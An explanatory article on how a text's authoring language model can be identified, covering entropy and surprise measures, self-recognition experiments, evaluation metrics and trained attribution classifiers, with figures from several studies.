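# How a text reveals which language model wrote it: token probabilities, style and internal signals

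## What it means to tell which language model wrote a text

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Attribution means working out which model wrote a given text. Investigators want it when they need to trace harmful content to a provider. It can also help to show that one model learned from another's outputs, a use that *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests directly.

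*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes several models' answers to the question of whether polar bears could move to new habitats if the Arctic changed too much. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, wrote about 270 words, with five numbered points under bold headings and a last paragraph that starts "In conclusion". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a single paragraph of about 85 words. The substance is nearly the same in both answers, which describe polar bears as specialised hunters of seals on sea ice that would struggle to settle elsewhere.

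An authorship cue is any measurable property of a text, or of a model's response to it, that makes one author model more probable than another. It is usually a property that appears more often in one model's writing than in another's, since one feature of one text seldom identifies the author. Length and layout, for example, are less dependable than they look. Given a prompt about coping with loneliness, Claude and ChatGPT both wrote numbered lists and ended with a sentence that began "Remember". Claude's list had seven numbered headings with short bullet points under each, while ChatGPT's had eleven numbered items, mostly of two full sentences.

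Sun and colleagues' classifier picked the right model out of five for 97.1% of the texts they held back for testing. There was some reason to expect few cues to which one wrote a text because, as they point out, the models share an architecture (the Transformer), a training objective and much of their training data.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose the text so far is "Polar bears mostly eat" and, for simplicity, that only three tokens can follow: "seals" with probability 0.7, "fish" with 0.2 and "meat" with 0.1. Software picks one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

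A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. At temperature $T$ the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 0, by convention, the software always picks the most probable token. Temperature is hard to detect from the text. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell five temperature settings of the same model apart, it was right 37.9% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. So the cues that identify a model probably come much more from the probabilities themselves than from how the software draws from them.

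Training sets those probabilities in two stages. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. They then train it further, for instance on example answers or human preferences, to produce a post-trained model that acts as an assistant. This second stage changes the writing a great deal. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a classifier told the base and post-trained versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, apart with 96.8% accuracy. Base models also differ from one another. A classifier identified which of four base models from different developers wrote a text 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for their post-trained versions, though this comparison is rough because the two groups answered different prompts.

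### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

The surprise of a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, $-\ln p$. If the word after "Polar bears mostly eat" is "fish", the surprise is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ nats. For "seals" it would be 0.36 nats.

Entropy is the surprise that the model expects before the next token arrives:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

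where $v$ runs over every possible next token. In the example this comes to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80 nats. A model that gave all its probability to one token would have an entropy of zero.

The perplexity of a text is the exponential of its average surprise per token. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have an average surprise of 1.04 nats, so the perplexity is $e^{1.04} \approx 2.8$. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to that model.

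When a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, the surprise of its tokens averages out to its entropy, a fact that *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses in its analysis. When another author wrote the text, the average surprise can be higher or lower than the model's entropy. If a second model gives "seals" only 0.2 and "fish" 0.7, its choices would average 1.43 nats of surprise under the first model, whose entropy is 0.80. An author who wrote "seals" every time would average just 0.36 nats. Low surprise alone is therefore poor proof of authorship, since dull or memorised text from anyone produces it too.

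The same numbers give a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a text under one candidate author divided by its probability under another. The word "fish" is 3.5 times as probable under the second model as under the first. One word is weak evidence, but the ratios of successive tokens multiply, and even a short paragraph has a hundred tokens.

### Activations, probes and steering

A model computes its probabilities from activations, which are vectors of numbers, one for each token at each layer. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream.

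A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations, for example to predict whether the model wrote the text it is reading. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations and checks whether the output changes. Asvin G. and Lindsey found both outcomes in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. Pushing its activations towards those that accompany surprising tokens raised the entropy of its output. The activations also followed an orderly path as the entropy of the next token changed, but pushing them along that path hardly changed the output.

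### Detection, attribution, verification and self-recognition

Detection means deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) treats detection as a choice between two classes, and attribution to a particular model as a harder problem with many classes. A method that does well at one may do poorly at the other. Ko and colleagues tested Binoculars, a method designed for detection, on attribution among five model families. It correctly attributed 45.6% of texts from familiar subjects and model versions, while several classifiers designed for attribution exceeded 99%.

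Most attribution experiments use a closed list of candidates that is certain to include the true author. Outside the laboratory, that certainty is often missing. A good closed-list score also depends on how closely the test data resemble the training data. When Ko and colleagues tested Sun and colleagues' method, it scored 99.6% on familiar subjects and model versions, and 65.3% when both were new.

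In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed language models a single text and asked which model had written it, without giving them a list to choose from. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and for 35.1% of those from eight other developers. It named the exact model for only 10.7% of all the texts. Because the results depend so heavily on the level of detail, a claim that models can or cannot attribute text needs to specify whether the author is a company, a model family or one version.

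*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as a decision to accept or reject a single claimed source. The two possible errors are a false match, which accepts the wrong source, and a false miss, which rejects the right one. The paper also distinguishes watermarks, which are signals planted deliberately, from fingerprints, which are traits a model has anyway. The authorship cues in ordinary model writing are fingerprints, and using them requires no cooperation from the developer.

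Self-recognition is verification in which a model judges whether it wrote a text itself. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, define it as a model's ability to distinguish its own outputs from text by other sources, and note that "self" could mean the same running copy, the same family or AI in general. Self-recognition is stated when the model gives an answer about authorship, and implicit when only its probabilities, activations or behaviour differ between its own text and other text.

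### Reading a text cold and judging one's own reply

If a user pastes in an essay and asks a model whether it wrote it, the model can only go by how the essay reads. It has no record of having written the essay, even if it did so in another conversation an hour earlier.

The situation changes when the text is part of a reply the model is still writing. Developers and researchers can insert text, called a prefill, at the start of the reply or inside it and let the model continue. For example, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model to think of a food and explain its interest, and started the reply with "Haggis is". Text that the model itself generated in the present context is on-policy. All other text is off-policy, including a prefill that the same model wrote in answer to a different prompt.

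In the haggis case, the model can use more than style. The activations it computed while reading the question, before the reply began, are still available to it. If they already favoured pizza, haggis does not match them. Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments suggest that the model does rely on such a comparison when judging prefills. A good score on prefills is therefore not evidence that a model can recognise its own prose elsewhere.

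St. Amand and colleagues tested an arrangement between these two. They put a candidate text either inside a user's message or into the conversation as one of the model's own earlier turns, then asked about authorship. A researcher can fill such a turn with any text, so the label "assistant" doesn't guarantee that the model wrote it.

### Three observers of the same text

An outside classifier is a separate program that learns from texts with known authors. It needs no access to the workings of any model it identifies.

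The candidate model's own probabilities and activations also provide evidence, but reading them takes more access. Reading activations requires inspecting the model as it runs, which commercial services rarely allow.

The model's stated answer is the easiest to obtain, since anyone can ask, but it has also produced the most conflicting results. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found poor self-recognition in the ten models it tested. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest models of late 2026 named the big three developers almost without error. These findings are compatible because Desai and colleagues asked newer models about text from any source, using them as outside classifiers that were prompted rather than trained for the task.

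The observers can disagree about the same text. A classifier may easily identify which model wrote it, while that model, when asked, answers that it did not. In that case the text contains identifying cues, but the model either doesn't detect them or doesn't use them in its answer.

### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% for a choice between two texts, 20% for a list of five equally common authors and 10% for a list of ten.

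Even so, accuracy can overstate the ability to recognise a text's author. Bai and colleagues collected 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, and asked each model whether it had written each text. A model that always answered "no" would be right about the 900 texts it hadn't written, and so would score 90% without recognising any of its own.

Two other measures expose this. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the model's own texts and the accuracy on everyone else's. St. Amand and colleagues score single texts in this way, so that a model with only one answer gets 50%. The F1 score, which Bai and colleagues report beside accuracy, combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of its own texts that it claims):

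$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table applies the measures to four hypothetical models, each tested on 100 of its own texts and 900 by others. The last model has some ability to recognize its own writing, since it labels 70 of its own texts as its own and wrongly does the same for 180 of the others.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
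|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Some real recognition | 79% | 75% | 40% |

The only model that recognises anything is less accurate than the one that always answers "no". A model can therefore score below 90% accuracy in a test like this and still have the ability, or score 90% without it. F1 also has a weakness, because a model that always answers "yes" scores 18% here without any skill.

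In detection, the most important error is often the false positive, where the detector labels a human text as machine-made. A teacher who checks thousands of essays needs a false positive rate close to zero, however high the overall accuracy is. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon produced one false positive in 9,687 human documents.

All these measures require a definite answer, but many observers produce a score instead, such as a perplexity or a probability of "yes", and someone must then choose a cut-off. AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, one of the model's own texts) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 50%. If three of the model's own texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three texts by others score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the model's own text scores higher in seven of the nine possible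 pairs, and the AUROC is 78%.

A model can have a perfect AUROC and still give useless answers. For example, if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 for every text it wrote and 0.1 for every other text, its AUROC is 100% because all its own texts rank above the rest. But "no" is more probable than "yes" for every text, so if the software takes the most probable answer, the answer is always "no" and the balanced accuracy is 50%.

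## How a model's uncertainty falls when it reads its own text

A researcher can measure a model's entropy at each token of a text without asking the model anything. The calculation ignores which token follows, so a model can be very certain of the wrong token. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for implicit self-recognition by having models read finished texts and averaging the entropy over the tokens.

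One paper found that large post-trained models are less uncertain when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. It also found a much larger difference in uncertainty between a model's own replies and ordinary web pages, but that difference is weaker evidence about authorship.

### Assistant replies and web text

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on C4, a large collection of English web text. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of choices for the next token. That number was about 1.02 at a typical token of the model's own replies and between five and six at a typical token of web text.

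The two sets of text differ in much more than authorship. Only the replies were in chat format, and they answered questions in an assistant's even style, while the web pages covered whatever people publish. Another assistant's replies might also have been far below 1.74 nats.

A second comparison has a similar problem because it doesn't separate authorship from role. A small Qwen model played the user in conversations with five post-trained models, and each of the five had lower entropy on the assistant's turns, which it had written itself, than on the user's. According to the paper's abstract, entropy on a model's own text is three to four times lower "across model families and size classes". That can't describe the gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers, because the paper finds almost no such gap in the smallest models.

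### Own answers and other models' answers

To isolate authorship better, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked five post-trained models the same 20 general questions, such as how vaccines work or how to make a good cup of coffee. The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat, and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented as assistant turns. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

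Each of the five models had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. Results from Llama alone could have meant that Llama writes plain prose that is easy for any model to predict, but then the other four would also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. If each model's lowest entropy had fallen on one of the five sets of answers at random, the chance of all five matching their own would have been about 1 in 3,000.

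The gap is modest, though. For models with around 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), mean entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers. This means the models effectively had roughly 10% to 50% more options per token when reading other models' answers. These are averages over many answers, so they don't show how often entropy would identify the author of a single text.

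### Model size and training stage

The gap between a model's entropy on its own text and on other models' text grows with model size. It was essentially absent in two models of about 2 billion parameters, one or both of which may have had slightly higher entropy on their own text, and it was largest in the 70-billion class. The experiment's design might explain some of this trend. The other models' answers always came from the same five large models, so a small model was comparing its own answers with those of larger models as well as different ones.

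Asvin G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B to see when the gap appears in training. The developer of this open model publishes checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last and rewards answers that a program can check. The table shows each checkpoint's entropy on its own text relative to the average for other models' text.

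| Checkpoint | Text in the assistant role | Text in the user role or without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No gap | No gap |
| After SFT | Lower on own text | Higher on own text |
| After DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

The result for the base checkpoint is less clear than it looks, because it compares a base model's own answers with answers by post-trained models, and base models write less predictable text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that the exponential of average entropy, which they call the branching factor, is roughly two to five times higher in base models than in their post-trained versions. So the OLMo-3 base model may have had some advantage on its own text that the difference in predictability cancelled out.

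The SFT result is more surprising. As Asvin G. and Lindsey describe them, neither SFT nor DPO trains a model on text it is generating at the time, yet a gap appeared after SFT and spread after DPO. A model apparently doesn't need to train on its own current outputs to develop the gap. They suggest that the selection of training examples, or the fact that post-training usually adjusts only the assistant's turns, may matter more.

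There is also a mathematical reason why exposure to its own text need not make a model more certain. Training on a text $x$ pushes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises $\ln p_\theta(x)$. If the texts are exact samples from the model, the average push is zero:

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x) = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The pushes cancel because the probabilities must sum to one. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a consistent result from an experiment in which a model repeatedly answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers. When each round used a single pass over exact samples, the model's entropy on its own outputs stayed flat for five rounds. If the answers are selected or ranked before training, the pushes are no longer guaranteed to cancel, so Asvin G. and Lindsey's suggestion about selection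 could still be right.

The OLMo-3 sequence comes from one model and may not hold for others. In the earlier OLMo-2 family, Yang and colleagues found that the largest drop in branching factor came from SFT in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO) and from DPO in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT). These figures measure how certain the models are when they write stories, and don't compare a model's own text with other text, but they show that a stage's effect can differ even between models from the same developer.

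### The assistant role and the persona

Chat models receive input with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read the same answers as assistant turns, as user turns and without any chat format. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three cases, and the gap was widest when they were presented as assistant turns. Presenting text as an assistant turn also lowered entropy, regardless of who wrote it. Llama's base version read the same texts and showed no special response to those written by the Instruct model.

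Asvin G. and Lindsey also instructed all five models to write as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Even when every writer and reader used the same persona, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap therefore also appears outside the default assistant's voice.

Llama also wrote texts under eight personas and read each text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the reading persona matched the writing one, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. The same network wrote all the texts, so entropy is apparently lower when a text is closer to what the model would write under its current instructions. For example, when Llama is instructed to write as a pirate, its usual prose is off-policy even though Llama wrote it.

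A model can also adapt to an unexpected voice as it reads. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, with instructions to answer as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. Llama then read each answer again under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens or so, its average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original instruction. By token 80 the difference was much smaller. A good predictor would show this pattern, because it infers a text's style from the opening and adjusts its predictions.

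### How surprise changes entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that part of the effect comes from how surprising each token is. In their account, a token that is more surprising than the model's predictions implied leaves the model less certain about what follows, and an unusually predictable token leaves it more certain.

They tested this by changing one token at a time. They took a fixed context in which the model's next-token probabilities had entropy $H$, and added a single token with surprise $S$. They then measured the entropy $H'$ at the next position. By repeating this with tokens from 20 ranks of the model's own list, from its favourite down to less likely ones, they found an approximately linear relationship:

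$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, $(S-H)/H$ is the relative excess surprise, or how far the token's surprise exceeded its expected value, as a fraction of that value. The slope $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to that excess, and the intercept $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

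In the polar bear example, the entropy was 0.80 nats. "Seals" has a surprise of 0.36 nats, which gives a relative excess of about −0.55. "Fish" has a surprise of 1.61 nats, which gives a relative excess of about +1.0. If $a$ were 0.2 and $\beta$ were zero (values chosen only for illustration), "seals" would lower the next entropy by 11%, to 0.71 nats, and "fish" would raise it by 20%, to 0.96 nats.

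When the model samples its own tokens at temperature 1, its surprise equals its entropy on average, so the excess surprise averages to zero. The first term of the equation then produces no lasting trend, and only the intercept can steadily lower entropy. The measured slope was similar in chat and on web text, but the intercept was close to zero when either the base or the post-trained Llama read web text and strongly negative in the chat format. In chat, entropy therefore dropped even after a token that was as surprising as expected.

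A separate test of the base model fits the equation. At temperature 1, the model's entropy stayed roughly flat as it wrote. At lower temperatures, which favour likely tokens more strongly, entropy fell, and at a high temperature it rose.

This may also help explain why other studies seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls over the course of a generation, in both base and post-trained models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, cite earlier work in which entropy per step rises as generations get longer, because errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability. This excludes the most surprising tokens, so by the equation above it should lower entropy. Cao and colleagues describe such truncation as the standard remedy for rising entropy, which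 fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested whether truncation accounts for the whole disagreement.

When someone else wrote the text, the excess surprises need not cancel. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses a standard identity for the average surprise of a reader $R$ on text by a generator $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln R(x)] = H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero only if they are identical. When they differ, the reader's average surprise is higher than the author's entropy. If reader and author are about equally uncertain, it is also higher than the reader's own probabilities predict, and by the proposed mechanism the reader's entropy should rise. An author as predictable as the one who always wrote "seals" could instead lower the reader's entropy.

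The steering tests mentioned earlier provide causal evidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the token the model had just read was, and averaged each group. They then pushed the model's activations halfway towards one group's average, the target, in the first 40 of its 80 layers. The output entropy moved with the targets, by roughly as much as the targets differed. When they instead steered towards activations that represent entropy, targets spanning 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. The difference between the two tests is large, though the comparison is not exact because they used different layers and steering strengths.

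The equation is limited evidence about authorship, because the experiment behind it compares chat with web text and includes no other model's answers. The chat measurements also come from the end of the prompt, where the added token opens the reply. An opening word may narrow down what follows far more than a word in the middle of a web page does, so the negative intercept might partly reflect position. A strongly negative intercept also seems unlikely to hold at every token, since entropy would then shrink by a constant fraction at each step.

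### Familiar text or recognised text

The five-model comparison meets the definition of implicit self-recognition, since entropy differs between a model's own text and other text. But "recognise" usually implies that the model identifies the text as its own, and the comparison doesn't establish this. Sampling favours words to which the model already assigns high probability, so its own text tends to provide more familiar contexts than another model's text does, and its predictions of the next word are more certain in those contexts.

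The identity above concerns surprise, and no theorem requires a model's entropy to be lower on its own text. The smallest models showed no such entropy gap. Results for perplexity are less informative, because the arithmetic comes closer to predicting lower average surprise on a model's own text. For example, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that a base model that handles images and text gave lower perplexity to its own reasoning than to GPT-4o's.

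Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for a simpler explanation, that a model can enter a low-entropy state because the text looks like an assistant's, without any information about who wrote it. When they replaced the start of a model's context with random tokens, entropy jumped and then fell again as the model continued, in both base and post-trained models. In another experiment, a base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of an answer, but a small post-trained model supplied single words wherever the base model was unsure. Those few words sharply lowered the base model's entropy. This explanation doesn't account for the preference for one assistant over another, since all five authors in Asvin G. and Lindsey's comparison wrote like assistants.

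Two of the paper's other results are harder to put down to familiar style. One comes from prefills like the haggis example. The words "Haggis is" were Llama's own, from its answer to a request to describe haggis. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when they followed the open request to think of a food than when they followed the request that had produced them. This held for all eight topics that Asvin G. and Lindsey tried, from sports to philosophers. (A sentence in the paper's main text gives the opposite direction, but the figure's caption and the abstract agree on this one.)

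The words were identical in both conditions, so their style cannot explain the difference. The requests differed, but the base model showed the reverse pattern, which counts against the explanation that open requests simply lead to less certain replies. The post-trained model's topic was also largely fixed before its first word. For every open request, its 50 replies named fewer topics than the base model's. Text that departs from what the model was about to write thus seems to raise the model's entropy, even when the text is in its own style.

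The other result concerns Llama's activations as it read conversations in one fixed format, with the assistant's turns written either by Llama itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The activations that track entropy and surprise moved in nearly perpendicular directions for the two sources. If Llama's own text were only easier to predict, one would expect them to follow the same path as for Qwen's text and stop at lower values. This suggests that Llama distinguishes internally between the two sources by more than the amount of surprise. But because the only other author was a much weaker model, the distinction could equally be between good and poor answers.

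Low entropy isn't enough to make a model identify a text as its own. G. found that Llama has very low entropy when reading famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, but still denies having written them. A more direct test of the entropy gap would compare a model's own passages with passages by other authors that are equally surprising to it, and check whether its entropy is still lower on the ones it wrote. The published comparisons don't match texts in this way.

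The evidence is also narrow. The main comparison and the experiments on size and training use twenty general-knowledge questions. Apart from OLMo-3, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Asvin G. and Lindsey describe them as well behind the frontier of their own time. They didn't test agents, whose contexts mix the model's words with web pages, files and the output of other programs. The only direct follow-up so far appears to be G.'s, on the same Llama model. No other group seems to have repeated the five-model comparison or published a reply to it.

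Researchers also don't know how a model computes the difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey suspect that it combines familiar style, the traits of the assistant persona and a comparison with what the model had intended to write. Surprise has been shown to influence entropy, but they don't know how the model's representation of surprise does this, or how much of the gap it explains. The model used a different pathway when it stated whether someone had prefilled its reply.

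## Classifiers that name the model behind a text

An outside classifier needs only the text, unlike a measurement of entropy, but a researcher must first collect plenty of writing by every candidate model. A good classifier makes few mistakes on text that resembles its training data. This was true for the language models of 2024 and seems true for those of 2026, although the newer studies differ too much in design to show whether accuracy has changed.

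### Training a classifier

Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to every candidate model. If one model had mostly answered questions about cooking and another questions about law, a classifier could have scored well just by recognizing the subject. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, labelled each text with the model that wrote it, and set aside 1,000 per model for testing.

Their classifier uses LLM2vec, a language model that other researchers had adapted to represent text as vectors instead of continuing it. It computes a vector for each of the first 512 tokens of a text and averages them into a single vector $h$. A final layer has one vector of weights, $w_k$, for each candidate author $k$, and computes the probability of that author:

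$$P(k \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, and the classifier picks the candidate with the highest probability. Since the probabilities add up to one, it always picks one of the candidates, even if none of them wrote the text.

Before training, the classifier's answers are little better than guesses. The training software goes through the labelled texts three times, eight at a time, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability assigned to each text's true author. It also adjusts a small set of extra parameters inside LLM2vec, so the vectors come to reflect differences between authors. The researchers then test the classifier only on texts they set aside, which it can't have memorised.

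### Accuracy on the models of 2024

The five chat systems in the main test were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Sun and colleagues also tested four small models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the post-trained versions in one group and the base versions in another. A fourth group was four sizes of one post-trained model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The last column of the table shows the range of accuracy when the classifier chose between only two models, where guessing gives 50%.

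| Candidates | Guessing | Accuracy, whole group | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat systems | 20% | 97.1% | 97.2–99.9% |
| Four small post-trained models | 25% | 96.3% | 96.1–99.9% |
| Their base versions | 25% | 87.3% | 81.7–98.4% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 25% | 59.8% | 63.1–85.5% |

For the chat systems, 97.1% accuracy means about 145 mistakes in 5,000 test texts. With that many texts, chance would move the figure by only about half a percentage point either way.

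One pair accounts for much of the lower result for base models. The classifier told the base versions of Llama and Qwen apart only 81.7% of the time, but scored above 95% on every other base pair. It told the post-trained versions of Llama and Qwen apart 97.8% of the time.

Models from one family usually share training data and methods, so it makes sense that the Qwen2.5 sizes were the hardest group to tell apart. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were nearly indistinguishable, with an accuracy of 63.1%. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, was easier to separate from each of the others, with accuracies of 83% to 86%. A classifier that is right 60% of the time among four versions is still of limited use for identifying which one wrote a particular text.

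### What raises or lowers accuracy

A classifier needs little text to identify the model. When Sun and colleagues gave it only the first token of each answer, it was right about 50% of the time for both the chat systems and the small post-trained models. Accuracy rose with more tokens and levelled off at around 256, or roughly 200 words. These tokens always came from the start of a reply, where assistants tend to use habitual phrasing, so a single word from the middle would probably reveal much less.

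The classifier needs more text for training. With only 10 training samples, accuracy on the four small post-trained models was 40.3%. Guessing among four candidates gives 25%, not the 20% the paper uses as its chance level, so the improvement over chance is smaller than the paper suggests. Accuracy kept rising with more samples and levelled off at about 10,000.

The choice of text model also affects accuracy. Four older text models (ELMo, BERT, T5 and GPT-2) scored between 90.5% and 92.1% on the chat systems, and LLM2vec made only about a third as many mistakes. The gap in scores was larger on base models, where the older text models scored 66% to 80% and LLM2vec scored 87.3%. A better text model seems to help most when the source models are harder to tell apart.

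Testing on new collections of prompts had a modest effect on accuracy. The small post-trained models had answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of mostly machine-written conversations. A classifier trained on those answers scored 92.4% on answers to WildChat prompts and 89.9% on answers to LmsysChat prompts, both of which come from collections of real users' requests. Unfamiliar prompts explain little of the drop on LmsysChat, because a classifier trained on answers to LmsysChat prompts reached only 91.8% there. Those answers are apparently harder to attribute. The candidate models stayed the same in all these tests, whereas Ko and colleagues' much lower result for the same method came from new subjects and new model versions together.

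Sampling settings leave hardly any trace in a text. Besides the temperature test described earlier, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four ways of choosing tokens from the same probabilities, such as always taking the most probable one or drawing only from the top few. Accuracy for pairs of methods was between 50.0% and 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. These results suggest that changing the temperature within the usual range wouldn't hide a model's identity. They come from a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and would be worth checking on others.

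### Simpler classifiers

Researchers could attribute text fairly well before they began fine-tuning large text models to do it. Many earlier methods count n-grams, which are short runs of words or characters. The two-word n-grams in "polar bears mostly eat" are "polar bears", "bears mostly" and "mostly eat", and the three-character n-grams in "seals" are "sea", "eal" and "als". A simple statistical model then learns which n-grams each author uses more often.

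In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) counted n-grams of words, characters and parts of speech in texts of about 300 to 500 words. They classified the texts with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The average F1 was 94.0% when the candidates were a human, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, and 91.1% when Claude replaced Flan-T5. These tests were easier than choosing among five chat systems because there were only three candidates and one was human.

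Sun and colleagues compared simple and complex classifiers more fairly by giving both the same texts, without punctuation or formatting. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each single word and word pair, identified the right chat system 85.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the more complex LLM2vec. Logistic regression made about three times as many mistakes, but its advantage is that a researcher can read the weights and see which phrases led to the answer.

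### Requiring several classifiers to agree

A wrong attribution can do more harm than no attribution, for instance if it leads a company to accuse a competitor of copying its model. To reduce this risk, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers with different architectures and training texts to assign a text to one of four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models). Their system names a family only if all three classifiers predict it.

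They tested it on 200,000 texts, 50,000 from each family:

| Method | Wrong attributions | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1,294 | 0 |
| Majority of the three | 1,080 | 0 |
| All three agree | 234 | 2,113 |

Taking a majority vote helped only a little. Requiring a unanimous vote removed about four fifths of the best classifier's mistakes but left 1.06% of the texts without a verdict. Bitton and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.04%. This is the share of other families' texts that the system wrongly attributes to a family, averaged over the four families. The system misattributes about three times as large a share of all texts, 0.12%, because each family's rate is calculated over the 150,000 texts by the other three families, so every text is counted three times.

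The improvement is also much smaller than it would be if the classifiers made independent mistakes. Individually, they misattributed 1.55%, 0.65% and 2.35% of the texts. If those mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong on fewer than one text in 200,000, but they agreed on the same wrong family 234 times. Some texts evidently resemble another family's writing in ways that all three classifiers detect. Adding more classifiers like these would probably not remove those errors.

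Abstaining should help most when the true author isn't on the list, and in two cases it did. The three classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of texts by Microsoft's phi-4 and on every text by xAI's Grok-1. But the system attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI, according to Copyleaks, the detection company where the three researchers work. The company says this raises questions about originality. DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's outputs, but the models might also write alike for other reasons, and the classifiers can't distinguish these explanations.

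### Accuracy on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on the leading models of 2026 with the same prompts and the same amount of training text. Ko and colleagues came closest, getting near-perfect results with the same method on familiar subjects and model versions.

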